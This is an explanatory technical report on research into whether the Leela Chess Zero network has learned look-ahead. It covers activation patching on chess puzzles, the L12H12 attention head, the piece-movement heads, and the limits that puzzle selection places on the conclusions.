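# Learned look-ahead in the Leela Chess Zero network

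## The Leela network and the question about it

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is a free, open-source chess engine that volunteers have been developing since 2018. It follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Lc0's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before the engine moves. Even without search, the network plays far better than most amateurs when it runs once per position and its most probable move is played.

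This is a bit odd, since chess seems to require thinking ahead. Human players work out what they will do after the opponent replies, and conventional engines do so on a huge scale. A network that runs once per move cannot try a move and see what happens. It may have learned enough rules of thumb about the current position to play without calculating. Or something inside that single run may represent future moves, and the choice of the present move may depend on them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) posed the question in roughly these terms in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and looked for the answer inside Leela's network. Later studies of the same network build on theirs. Following their usage, this report uses "Leela" for the network alone and "the engine" for the network and search together.

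The rules-of-thumb answer is plausible. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good and can be seen in the current position, so a network could learn to play them without representing any later move. Earlier research on networks of this general type also suggests that they tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which is roughly how a large collection of such rules would work.

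### A knight sacrifice, and how to count it

A puzzle from Jenner and colleagues illustrates the question. It is White's turn, and the only winning move is knight to g6, giving check. Black's only response is to take the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

White's knight move gives up a piece for no material in return, and it is correct only because of the rook move that follows. So if Leela puts most of its probability on knight to g6, either its computation involves the rook move or it has learned in training to associate this arrangement of pieces directly with the knight move.

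Chess players would call the puzzle a mate in two, because they usually count a turn by each side as one move. In the research literature, each turn is a separate move (a "ply" in chess jargon), so the knight move is the 1st move, the pawn capture is the 2nd and the rook move is the 3rd. The square where a piece lands is the move's target square, which is g6 for the 1st and 2nd moves and h4 for the 3rd. The whole sequence, with best play by both sides, is the principal variation.

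Two papers on the network count distance differently. Jenner and colleagues count from the current move, so a move "2 turns ahead" is the 3rd move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead", but counts the current move as the 1st. The 7th move is therefore six turns after the current one, and the full sequence has four moves by the player and three by the opponent.

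Some of the disagreement about Leela is over the meaning of terms, which this report uses as follows. Look-ahead means representing specific future moves and using them to choose the present move. Search means choosing a move by comparing the outcomes of several possible lines of play. A multi-move pattern is a learned configuration of pieces that signals a good first move because certain later moves are available. A network can recognise such a pattern without working through those moves. Which of these descriptions fits Leela is still in dispute.

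### The engine and its search

The engine's search program is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root, and it decides where to extend the tree by combining two outputs of the network: the policy (the probability for each legal move) and the value (the chances of a win, a draw and a loss). Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out the rule. Starting at the root, the program gives every available move *a* a score and follows the move whose score is highest, then does the same in the next position. The score is

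$$Q_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average result of everything examined so far below that move, $p_a$ is the policy's probability for it, $n_a$ is the number of times the program has visited it, $n$ is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The program therefore tends to visit a move if its results have been good, or if the policy gives it a high probability and it has had few visits. When the program reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network on it once. It then passes the win probability minus the loss probability back up the path, flipping the sign at each turn because the players alternate. It scores checkmates and drawn endings exactly, without the network. When the budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits.

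If the policy gives the knight sacrifice a small probability, the search rarely visits it at first. But once a visit follows the line through the pawn capture to the rook's checkmate, *Q* for the knight move rises and the search visits it more often. The engine has literally looked ahead, using code that people wrote for that purpose.

Researchers switch the search off because the engine clearly looks ahead when it searches, and observing this reveals little about the network. When the network runs only once per move, any look-ahead must happen inside it, where nobody programmed it.

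Another way to play without a tree is to make each legal move in turn, run the network on each resulting position and pick the move whose position has the best value. In puzzle tests by Lc0 (2024), this was typically about 150 rating points stronger than playing the policy's top move. But it needs around 20 runs of the network per decision, and Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, fairly describe it as emulating a search one move deep, since an outside program supplies a little look-ahead. Playing from the policy avoids this, and the research mostly concerns the policy. In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues report that their results also hold for the value output, probably because the two outputs share almost all of the network.

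### What the training rewards

The policy learns from the search. For each position in a self-play game, the engine runs its search, records how many visits each root move received and divides by the total. If 540 of 600 visits went to knight to g6, the target for that move is 0.9. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy between target and policy,

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

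where $\pi(a)$ is a move's share of the visits and $p(a)$ is the network's probability for it. The loss is smallest when the two distributions match. The value output learns from the final result of the game.

In the usual AlphaZero loop, the network being trained also guides the search that produces its training targets. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a model continually generating stronger, search-assisted versions of itself and then learning from their play. The Leela project trained the network that Jenner and colleagues studied slightly differently, using searches guided by an earlier model, but the objective is much the same.

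So training pushes the network to produce in one run what a search found by running a network hundreds of times. This gives some reason to expect look-ahead, but I would not call it evidence, because the loss depends only on the final probabilities, however the network computes them. A network with a fixed number of layers also cannot replay a search of that size step by step, so it must compress the search somehow. One way to do that is to learn a good stock of multi-move patterns.

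The training target is also imperfect. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out that visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player without search. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a network playing without it will reach different ones. Neither flaw seems to explain the puzzles Leela gets wrong, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on those puzzles, they found that the resulting target nearly always favours the solution.

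### How well it plays without search

Most of the research concerns one network, T82-768x15x24h. The name gives its dimensions: vectors of 768 numbers, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. It was the strongest network the project officially supported when Jenner and colleagues began their work.

Chess strength is usually stated as an Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to scoring about three quarters of the available points. The available figures for search-free play are these:

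| Network and way of choosing moves | Opponents | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T82, policy | Layer-by-layer versions of itself and a reference Leela policy | 2268 | Sandmann and colleagues, 2025 (revised 2026) |
| T82, policy | Lichess, bullet / blitz / rapid | 2306 / 2099 / 2237 | Sandmann and colleagues, 2025 (revised 2026) |
| A slightly smaller Leela network, policy | Lichess, blitz and rapid | over 2600 | Jenner and colleagues, 2024 |
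| BT4, policy | Other search-free networks | 2374 | Monroe and colleagues, 2026 |
| BT4, value of each legal move | Other search-free networks | 2466 | Monroe and colleagues, 2026 |

The smaller network's Lichess rating is several hundred points higher, the opposite of what their sizes would suggest. Part of the reason may be that Sandmann and colleagues had their bots sample the first five moves from the policy, for variety. A bot's rating also depends on who plays against it. Miłosz and colleagues note that one search-free DeepMind network has a rating of 2895 against humans in Lichess blitz and 2299 in a tournament of engines. They also object to the label "grandmaster-level", common in this literature, because nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. The ratings support little more than calling the networks strong and well beyond most amateurs. Sandmann and colleagues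 also tested T82 on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. It solved 88.6% of them, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move by the player was right or the line ended in checkmate.

T82 is no longer the project's best network. Lc0's *Best Networks* ranks it below BT3 and two versions of BT4, one of which, BT4-it332, is the one the project enters in engine competitions. BT4 has about 191 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Monroe and colleagues found that the full engine was over 100 Elo points stronger with BT4 than with an older Leela network of similar size but different design.

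### Inside the network

A forward pass is one full run of a position through the network. Leela is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. A language model cuts text into tokens and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and each has a vector of 768 numbers. At the start, the vector for h4 encodes what is on h4, which squares some piece could reach from h4 in one move, and a few general facts such as castling rights. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the network does not have to learn to play White and Black separately.

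Fifteen layers then revise the 64 vectors. Each layer adds an update to the vector already at each square, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Training does not force the vector for h4 to remain about h4, but Jenner and colleagues found that the vector at a square consistently related to that square in meaningful ways. Most of their experiments would make little sense without this regularity.

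Each layer has two steps. The attention step moves information between squares, and the feed-forward step applies a small network to each square's vector separately. Within the 15 layers, information about h4 can therefore reach g6 only through attention.

Attention works as follows. From each square's vector, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector (which has nothing to do with the value of a position). Monroe and Chalmers give the standard formulas. For squares *i* and *j*,

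$$e_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})},\qquad z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

The score $e_{ij}$ is high when the query of square *i* matches the key of square *j*, and *d* is the number of entries in each of those vectors. The middle formula, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Square *i* then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Information therefore flows from the key square to the query square. If g6 is the query and h4 is the key, a large weight means that g6 is receiving information from h4.

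Each set of queries, keys and values is an attention head. Leela has 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, for a total of 360. Every head has its own 64 × 64 table of weights, which makes 4,096 weights per head and about 1.5 million for one forward pass. Any square can receive information from any other, whereas in most language models a token can receive information only from earlier ones.

The project's older networks used convolutions, in which each square exchanges information only with its neighbours. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), information about what stands on h8 therefore needs at least seven hops to reach a1. In a transformer, it can get there in a single layer.

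Leela also has a component that ordinary transformers lack, called smolgen. It adds a term computed from the entire board to each attention score before the softmax. To do this, it compresses all 64 vectors into one short summary, then expands the summary into a 64 × 64 table of adjustments for each head. The designers wanted distant squares to interact strongly in open positions and weakly when pawns block the way. By Lc0's estimate, smolgen lets a network play as if it were 50% larger while slowing it by only 10%. Monroe and colleagues now call the idea Geometric Attention Bias. Smolgen makes the network harder to study, because a given attention weight may depend on any part of the board. Jenner and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by analyzing the final weights without tracing how they were produced.

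Jenner and colleagues and Cruz put the network's size at 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues give about 95 million for the same network. The original T82 takes as input the current position and the seven before it. Jenner and colleagues wanted to run the network on slightly altered positions, for which a believable history would be hard to invent, so they trained a copy further until it played equally well without any history. Cruz used that copy, while Sandmann and colleagues used the original for most of their work.

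### Where a future move might be

The last part of the network that matters here is the policy head, which turns the final vectors into move probabilities. It transforms each square's vector in two ways, once for the square's role as a starting point (the source) and once for its role as a target. The score of a move from square *s* to square *t* is then

$$\text{score}(s\to t)=S(h_s)\cdot T(h_t)$$

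where $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the final vectors of the two squares, and *S* and *T* are the two transformations. The program discards illegal moves and applies a softmax to the remaining scores. Pawn promotions need some additional machinery, but no other square's final vector enters the score of an ordinary move.

The score of the knight sacrifice on g6 depends on the final vectors of g6 and of the square the knight leaves, but not on the final vector of h4. If Leela chooses the sacrifice because of the rook's arrival on h4, attention must have carried information about that arrival to one of those two squares before the last layer finished.

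The network's output ties the present move to its source and target squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the earlier layers treat future moves the same way. If so, the middle layers would store information about the rook move at d4 or h4. The architecture doesn't require this. A network could spread such information over the whole board, or keep it on squares with no obvious connection to the move. The Lc0 team noticed something like the second case in BT4, where about half the heads in layer 12 draw on b2, b4 and a3, seemingly arbitrary squares that may store facts about the whole position. An experiment can test the guess. If it is right, altering the vector at h4 partway through the forward pass should weaken the network's preference for knight to g6 far more than altering the vector at a square that has no role in the line.

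## Which squares matter: swapping activations between two positions

Jenner and colleagues ran this experiment on 22,500 puzzles, and the guess was right on average. Partway through the forward pass, the square where the 3rd move will land has an unusually large influence on Leela's choice of the 1st move. But they chose the puzzles carefully, which affects how much we can conclude from the result about Leela in general.

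### Choosing the puzzles

The puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess site, which generates them automatically from human games. In each one, the player to move has an advantage and only one move keeps it. Lichess also supplies the principal variation. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles whose principal variation had at least three moves and kept 2.5% of them.

Many puzzles are easy enough to solve without calculating, so the researchers removed these first. They judged difficulty using Little Demon 2, a small convolutional version of Leela with 390,000 parameters, less than half a percent as many as Leela. They dropped a puzzle if Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. In the knight puzzle, this rule covers both the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate, but not the opponent's moves. Lichess's own difficulty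 ratings reflect how human players fared, and puzzles that are hard for people may not be hard for a network.

They also dropped every puzzle in which Leela gave any of the player's moves a probability below 50%. If Leela solves a puzzle by looking ahead, the principal variation is the line to look for inside the network. If it gets the puzzle wrong, it may have represented one of many bad lines instead, and there is no obvious way to know which.

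The last requirement was a predictable reply, meaning that Little Demon 2 had to assign the opponent's 2nd move a probability of at least 50%. Jenner explained to the interviewer Daniel Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that if the opponent has two good replies, the player's next move depends on which one comes, so researchers no longer know which future move to look for. The knight puzzle avoids this problem because Black can only take the knight.

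Cruz, who reused these puzzles, says Jenner and colleagues used stricter cut-offs (5% for the player's moves and 70% for the reply), so the exact figures are slightly uncertain.

Jenner and colleagues chose their thresholds after looking at a few puzzles by hand, and they report that they did not tune them to the results of their experiments. But early results did prompt them to filter with a weak network. In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that ordinary tactics puzzles gave promising but noisy results, often with small effects, and that the results became cleaner as soon as the team dropped the puzzles that a weak network could solve. Jenner thinks this is because pattern matching was enough for many of the dropped puzzles. That may well be right, but the averages below still describe positions chosen partly because the effect shows up well in them.

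### How the swap works

To find out where Leela stores the information behind its choice of move, the researchers compare the original, "clean" position with an almost identical "corrupted" one in which the right move no longer works. In the knight puzzle, they change h6, presumably by putting something on that square, because h6 has to be empty for a rook on h4 to check the king on h8. With the h-file blocked, White gets nothing in return for sacrificing the knight.

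The technique is called activation patching, and it works like this:

1. Run Leela on the clean position and record the probability of knight to g6.
2. Run it on the corrupted position and save the vector at every square after every layer.
3. Run it on the clean position again, but at one layer replace the vector at one square, say h4, with the saved vector for the same square and layer. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the new probability of knight to g6.

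Covering every square and every layer takes 64 × 15 = 960 runs of the third kind per puzzle.

The replacement is the vector that Leela computed for h4 in a nearly identical position. It differs from the original only through the effects of the edit at h6, so the swap removes only those effects from h4. At the input, the two h4 vectors are identical because the positions differ only at h6. If swapping them in layer 10 makes the knight move much less probable, then attention must have carried some effect of the edit to h4 by that point, and later layers must have used it.

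The direction of the swap also determines what the experiment tests. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post with almost the same title as the paper, explains that copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the replaced information was necessary for the right answer, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the copied information is sufficient to restore it. Jenner and colleagues only copied corrupted activations into clean runs, so their results do not show that the right vector at h4 would be enough to make Leela play the sacrifice.

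Even as a test of necessity, patching may miss effects spread over several components, as Cruz points out. For example, if two squares hold the same information, replacing the activations on one of them may change very little.

### Finding a suitable corrupted position

The results depend heavily on which corrupted position is used. Jenner's team first swapped activations from other puzzles picked at random. Many parts of the network then seemed important, unsurprisingly, since the two positions had so little in common. Small manual edits to the position worked much better, if they changed the best move for a reason that wasn't obvious. The team then automated the editing with the help of Little Demon 2.

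For each puzzle, their program generates a few hundred candidates, each with one edit. It adds a pawn of either colour to an empty square, removes a pawn, or moves some other piece to an empty square. It discards illegal positions and keeps a candidate only if it meets these conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%. If the move is still good in the edited position, a swap has no reason to have any effect.
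- Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2, which would take a probability of 10% to about 8%. Larger falls often have a plain cause, such as an enemy pawn that now attacks the square where the piece lands.
- Leela's estimate of the position, measured as the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, rises by no more than 0.1. Otherwise the old move may look worse only because the edit has created a far better one, for instance by leaving the opponent's queen where the player can capture it.

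From the remaining candidates, the program picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities least overall. It measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The chosen edit therefore changes Leela's move but barely changes the output of the small network, Little Demon 2. The parts of Leela that respond to the edit probably help explain why Leela solves the puzzle and Little Demon 2 does not. Jenner and colleagues expect such edits to affect look-ahead but have little effect on shallow rules of thumb.

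This design seems sensible, but Little Demon 2 has only 390,000 parameters. A rule too elaborate for a network that small could still fit easily into Leela, along with many similar rules.

The procedure also favours edits that spoil a later move, such as blocking the h-file, because it excludes the obvious ways of spoiling the 1st. Leela rejects the original move in the corrupted position, so its activations must reflect the problem somewhere. The experiment is good at finding where, but less suited to measuring how much Leela relies on future moves in general.

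### The measure

Jenner and colleagues measure the effect of a swap by the log-odds reduction. If the correct move has probability *p* before the swap and *p′* after it, the reduction is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Suppose Leela gives knight to g6 a probability of 50%. The odds are then 1 to 1, and their logarithm is 0. A reduction of 1.88, which is the main result of the experiment, brings the log-odds to −1.88, and

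$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}}\approx 0.13$$

so the probability falls from 50% to about 13%. Put another way, the swap divides the odds of the correct move by about 6.6, wherever they started. The effect on the probability itself depends on the starting point:

| Probability before the swap | After a reduction of 1.88 | After a reduction of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 37% |
| 70% | 26% | 57% |
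| 90% | 58% | 84% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% |

The paper's example, a fall from 50% to 13%, is the most dramatic these puzzles allow, or close to it, because the filters exclude any puzzle in which Leela starts below 50%. If Leela starts at 90%, a log-odds reduction of 1.88 still leaves the correct move as its top choice. A large reduction therefore means that the swapped vector mattered, but not necessarily that Leela would have played a different move.

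### The results, layer by layer

In the knight puzzle, the most important square changes during the forward pass. In an early layer, the swap does the most damage at h6, where the edit was made. h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 matters most in the late ones. The averages over all puzzles follow the same order, from the corrupted square to the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square.

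Leela's architecture explains the beginning and end of this sequence. The inputs differ only at the edited square, so any difference between the two runs in the early layers must come from there. At the end, the policy head reads the final vector at g6, so damage there affects the output directly.

Nothing in the architecture makes h4 important, since attention can carry information from h6 to g6 in a single step without involving h4. Yet swapping activations at the 3rd move's target square at layer 10 reduces the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. After layer 12, swaps at the 1st move's target square have the largest effect. This seems to be partly because an attention head called L12H12 often carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's.

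To judge whether 1.88 is large, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle and averaged these maxima over all the puzzles. At layer 10, this average is 0.55.

This comparison is demanding because the principal variation fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance, while the competitor is whichever of 61 other squares mattered most in each puzzle. If the target square were no more important than the others, it would beat all 61 in only about one puzzle in 62, and its average effect would be well below the competitor's. Instead, its average effect is more than three times as large.

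Jenner told Filan that this makes it unlikely that the target squares matter only because of some rule of thumb. Many of the 61 other squares must matter for ordinary chess reasons, which gives the argument some support. But the argument doesn't show what the vector at h4 contains, and a network that recognised multi-move patterns would also need information about whether the rook can use h4.

The effect also varies widely around its average of 1.88. Jenner and colleagues give a margin of ±0.04, equal to two standard errors. Over 22,500 puzzles, that implies a standard deviation of about 3, considerably larger than the average. Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they occur but are not consistent. A small intervention often lowers a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, and sometimes much lower, while some puzzles show essentially no effect. The team examined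 some of those by hand and felt able to explain them. Jenner conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers, and it is easy to find explanations for individual puzzles after the fact.

The results are similar for the value output, measured by the fall in the log-odds of winning. Because the value head uses the vectors of all 64 squares rather than just two, the importance of the 3rd move's target square is not just a result of how the policy head works.

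Cruz repeated the patching on the same network and puzzles, grouping the puzzles by length, and got much the same curves. This confirms the calculation, but it isn't independent evidence because the positions are the same. In the last layer, the effect of the "other" squares rises unexpectedly. Cruz found that this usually comes from the destination square of Leela's top move in the corrupted position. A swap there probably gives another move a high score, which lowers the probability of the correct move.

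### Squares with little effect

The original guess was that Leela represents future moves on their source or target squares, but the results support this only for target squares. The source square of the 3rd move generally has little effect. Even the 1st move's source square matters much less than its target, although the policy head uses both. Jenner and colleagues are not certain why. Cruz took the puzzles in which the first two moves share a target and grouped them by which source squares coincide with other squares in the line. He found no significant effect of the source squares in any group.

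Swapping activations on the squares of the 2nd move also has little effect. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, since the filters select for obvious replies. The other is that overlooking the best reply need not make the network rate the 1st move any lower. If Leela doesn't account for the pawn taking the knight, it should rate knight to g6 higher, if anything.

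In most of the puzzles, the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square, as on g6 in the example, so the 2nd move's target can't be tested separately. Jenner and colleagues therefore also looked at the puzzles where the two targets differ. There, the 2nd move's target is one of the "other" squares, and swaps on those squares still have much smaller effects than swaps on the 1st move's target. Cruz also found no significant direct role for a 2nd move with its own target square, although a probe can read that move from the network's activations.

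A simpler explanation for some of these missing effects may be that a swap can only reveal information that differs between the two positions. In the knight puzzle, the rook stands on d4 and the pawn can capture on g6 whether or not something blocks the h-file. Leela could store both facts in the places the guess suggests, and the swap would replace them with near-identical copies. A fair test of the 2nd move would need corrupted positions in which the opponent's best reply changes, which the procedure does not select for. The weak results for source squares and for the 2nd move are therefore poor evidence that Leela stores nothing there.

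### What the selection does to the conclusion

The 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones. These shares imply that about 4.4% of the puzzles with a shared target passed the filters, compared with 0.8% of the others. Jenner and colleagues attribute the difference to sacrifices, in which the player gives up a piece and the opponent captures it where it landed. These are probably especially hard for Little Demon 2, so the filters keep many of them.

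This matters more because the effects are generally much stronger in the puzzles where the two targets coincide. The appendix plots the patching results for each group as curves, without numerical averages. The overall pattern is similar in both groups.

Cruz further divides the puzzles with three-move lines by which moves share a target square. Swapping at the 3rd move's target square has the largest effect when the first two moves share a target. The effect is smaller when all three moves land on different squares, and smallest when the 3rd move lands on the same square as the 2nd, as when the player captures the piece that has just moved. The average of 1.88 therefore mostly reflects sacrifices and similar exchanges, and it would probably have been lower if the puzzles had kept their original mix.

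Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be inherently "more interesting" for Leela, or that some of the components they found specialise in them. It could also be that a sacrifice has few merits visible in the current position, whereas a fork or a strong developing move has some that would still support it after a swap removed the information about later moves.

None of this explains away the difference between the squares. The filters for puzzles and corrupted positions use only the outputs of two networks, not which squares matter inside Leela, so they could hardly make the 3rd move's target square stand out from 61 others unless Leela did keep important information there. A carefully selected set of positions is enough to support the claim that Leela sometimes uses information tied to the square of a future move, and Jenner and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming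 look-ahead in every position. They called the findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in their preprint and "clear evidence" in the conference version. The earlier wording better describes what a selected sample can establish, although whether "look-ahead" is the right word is a separate question.

It is unclear how common the effect is. Puzzles are unusual positions, and the experiment uses only one in forty of them. Jenner writes in the post that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less prevalent in random positions, and that much of Leela's playing strength comes from making very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. The effect could therefore be real and still account for only a modest part of how well Leela plays.

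Because the experiment uses only puzzles that Leela solves, it also can't show whether Leela represents the correct 3rd move even when it chooses the wrong 1st move, or whether it chooses the wrong move because that information is missing.

Filan asked Jenner whether Leela uses no look-ahead in the positions where these methods find none, or whether the methods fail to detect it. Jenner said this was hard to know, but guessed that some look-ahead is always going on, because it is probably difficult for a neural network to switch off a circuit completely in some contexts. In many positions, rules of thumb would be enough to find the move, so disrupting the look-ahead would not change the answer. Patching could not confirm this guess, because it measures only changes in the output and so cannot distinguish look-ahead that doesn't affect the move from no look-ahead.

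## Attention heads that link future moves to the present one

Swapping activations square by square showed that, in the knight puzzle, h4 matters in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones, but it did not show how information gets from one square to the other. Only attention moves information between squares, so some of Leela's 360 attention heads must link the two, either directly or through other squares. Jenner and colleagues found one head that often links them directly, and a group of heads that seem to help work out what a piece would do on the square where it lands.

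### Finding L12H12

The researchers looked for important heads much as they had looked for important squares. In each run, they replaced one head's output with its output for the corrupted position and let the rest of the network run as usual. Testing every head takes 360 runs per puzzle. On average, replacing the output of head L12H12 lowers the log-odds of the correct move far more than replacing that of any other head.

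The paper explains the name L12H12 as the 12th head in the 12th layer, but the numbering almost certainly starts at zero. The layer axes in its plots run from 0 to 14. The attention layers are also numbered 0 to 14 in lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps*, a guide to a software library that can load the same network. L12 is therefore the 13th layer of 15, and H12 is presumably the 13th head of 24. By the same count, "layer 10" in the patching results is the 11th layer. Only two layers after L12 can pass the information from L12H12 on to other squares.

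L12H12 stands out among the heads, but its average effect is modest. Jenner and colleagues report that swapping its output reduces the log odds by 0.49 for the value output, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 38%, and they describe the head as just as important for the policy. Swapping the layer 10 vector at the 3rd move's target square has an average effect of 1.88. If L12H12 were the only route out of that square, the two swaps should have similar effects, so much of the information probably takes other routes.

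### One weight out of 4,096

Vasil Georgiev, one of the paper's authors, first noticed L12H12 and guessed that it moves information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target. In the knight puzzle, the relevant attention weight has g6 as the query and h4 as the key.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the corresponding weight is the largest of the 4,096 in the head's table. A pair of squares chosen at random would be this pair in about 0.02% of puzzles. The weights for each query square add up to 1, so each weight is a share of that square's attention. When the weight from h4 to g6 is the largest in the table, g6 gives a larger share of its attention to h4 than any other square gives to any single source.

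A large weight doesn't prove that the information matters, because later layers could ignore it. Jenner and colleagues therefore set this one weight to zero and left the others alone. If $z_{g6}$ is what g6 normally receives from the head, it now receives

$$z'_{g6}=z_{g6}-\alpha_{g6,h4}\,v_{h4}$$

where $\alpha_{g6,h4}$ is the weight and $v_{h4}$ is the value vector of h4. The head still carries information from h4 to every other square, and g6 still receives information from every square except h4.

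Setting this weight to zero lowers the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in at least 2,250 puzzles, more than 10% of the total. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%, or 90% to 67%. The intervention changes one of about 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass.

As a control, the researchers kept this weight and zeroed the other 4,095 together, which had a much smaller effect. The weights add up to 64 (1 for each query square), and a single weight can be at most 1, so the control removes at least 98% of the head's total weight. Jenner told Filan that completely zeroing some random other head also has very little effect.

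The ablation result is strong evidence that Leela uses the path from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. If the damage came only from disturbing the network, the control should have done more damage. The ablation also needs no corrupted position, so it avoids a weakness of the patching experiments, whose results depended on how the researchers chose their edits. The timing fits the patching results, in which the 1st move's target square matters more than the 3rd's after layer 12.

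The control is less demanding than the number 4,095 suggests, though. Only 63 of those weights carry information to g6. The rest carry it to other squares, and that information then has only two layers in which to reach a square that affects the knight move's score. When g6 attends almost entirely to h4, the 63 weights are already close to zero. The comparison therefore shows that this link is the head's main contribution to the decision, but not that information from h4 is more necessary at g6 than information from other squares.

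### Why the effect is limited to some puzzles

In most of the puzzles, cutting the link lowers the log-odds by less than 1.5, partly because L12H12 is specialised. Cruz found that it matters most when the first two moves share a target square, and especially when the line ends in checkmate.

Jenner and colleagues found similar evidence when they repeated the ablation on the 17% of puzzles in which the first two moves have different targets. In these puzzles, swapping the output of L12H12 has a much smaller effect, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one. The head may have a different, less important role in those positions.

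In the knight puzzle, the first two moves share the target g6, so information arriving there could relate to either move. In these puzzles the two targets differ, and cutting the link to the 2nd move's target has even less effect than cutting the link to the 1st move's. This counts somewhat against the idea that Leela goes back through the line one move at a time, with L12H12 passing information from the 3rd move to the opponent's reply. However, both effects are small, and the head may not work as it usually does in these puzzles.

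Other heads may also carry the information, in which case Leela could lose the link through L12H12 and still find the move. Cruz identified four further candidates (L12H17, L13H3, L11H10 and L11H13), though the roles of the last two are less clear. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the ablation on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, they found that the path through L12H12 also seems to operate in some of them.

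In the remaining puzzles, Leela may look ahead in another way or find the move without looking ahead. It is hard to tell which, because cutting one weight could have a small effect in either case.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

L12H12 could pass on useful information only if information about the rook move had already reached h4. Jenner and colleagues think other heads help compute the move's consequences. They call these piece movement heads because each one's attention weights closely resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a knight head, for example, a square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away.

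"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" identifies 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads from attention patterns in random positions. They make up more than a fifth of the network's 360 heads and are spread fairly evenly over its 15 layers. The heads were classified by eye, so the exact counts probably depend somewhat on who classified them.

The patterns appear for randomly chosen squares, whether or not the relevant piece is standing there. This makes the heads potentially useful for look-ahead. For example, a rook head can link h4 to the rest of the h-file while the rook is still on d4. The patterns also look much the same whether one fixes the key and varies the query or does the reverse. This makes sense because a knight, bishop or rook can generally move back to the square it came from.

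The researchers saw weaker signs of heads for the other pieces and left them out. Their puzzles contain few king moves. Pawns capture and advance differently, and different heads seem to handle each kind of move. Leela has at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because it mostly combines rook and bishop heads to cover the queen's moves.

### Cutting off the consequences of the 3rd move

If these heads help the network work out the consequences of a future move, stopping them from carrying information out of that move's target square should reduce the network's performance. In each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues chose the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move and set every attention weight with that move's target square as the key to zero. For example, if the 3rd move was a rook move to h4, they stopped all the rook heads from carrying information out of h4.

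The researchers made an exception for the links from h4 to d4, the square the rook comes from in the example. They left these intact so that the network could still take account of the rook's move to h4 but not of what the rook would do there.

The paper also uses only puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three moves, so that something remains to be worked out after the 3rd move. This excludes the knight puzzle, where the rook move is already checkmate, from the result, though the paper uses it to explain the intervention.

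Intervening on the piece movement heads lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. That is a much larger share than for L12H12, but the intervention is also far bigger. For a rook move, it covers about 1,800 weights (29 heads with 63 receiving squares each), compared with one for L12H12. The two percentages also come from different sets of puzzles, so they don't show that piece movement heads matter six times as much.

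There were two controls, and both had little effect:

- **Heads for other pieces.** The researchers cut the links out of the same target square, but in the heads for the wrong piece types. For a rook move, these would be the knight and bishop heads.
- **A random square.** They cut the links out of a randomly chosen square instead of the 3rd move's target.

The control with the wrong pieces is the more informative one. If the target square mattered only because it was generally important in the position, cutting its links in the knight and bishop heads should often hurt too. The effect seems to depend on which squares the arriving piece could reach.

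The random square is a fairly weak baseline, since many squares have little to do with a given puzzle's solution. A comparison with the most important other square, as in the patching experiment, would have been more convincing.

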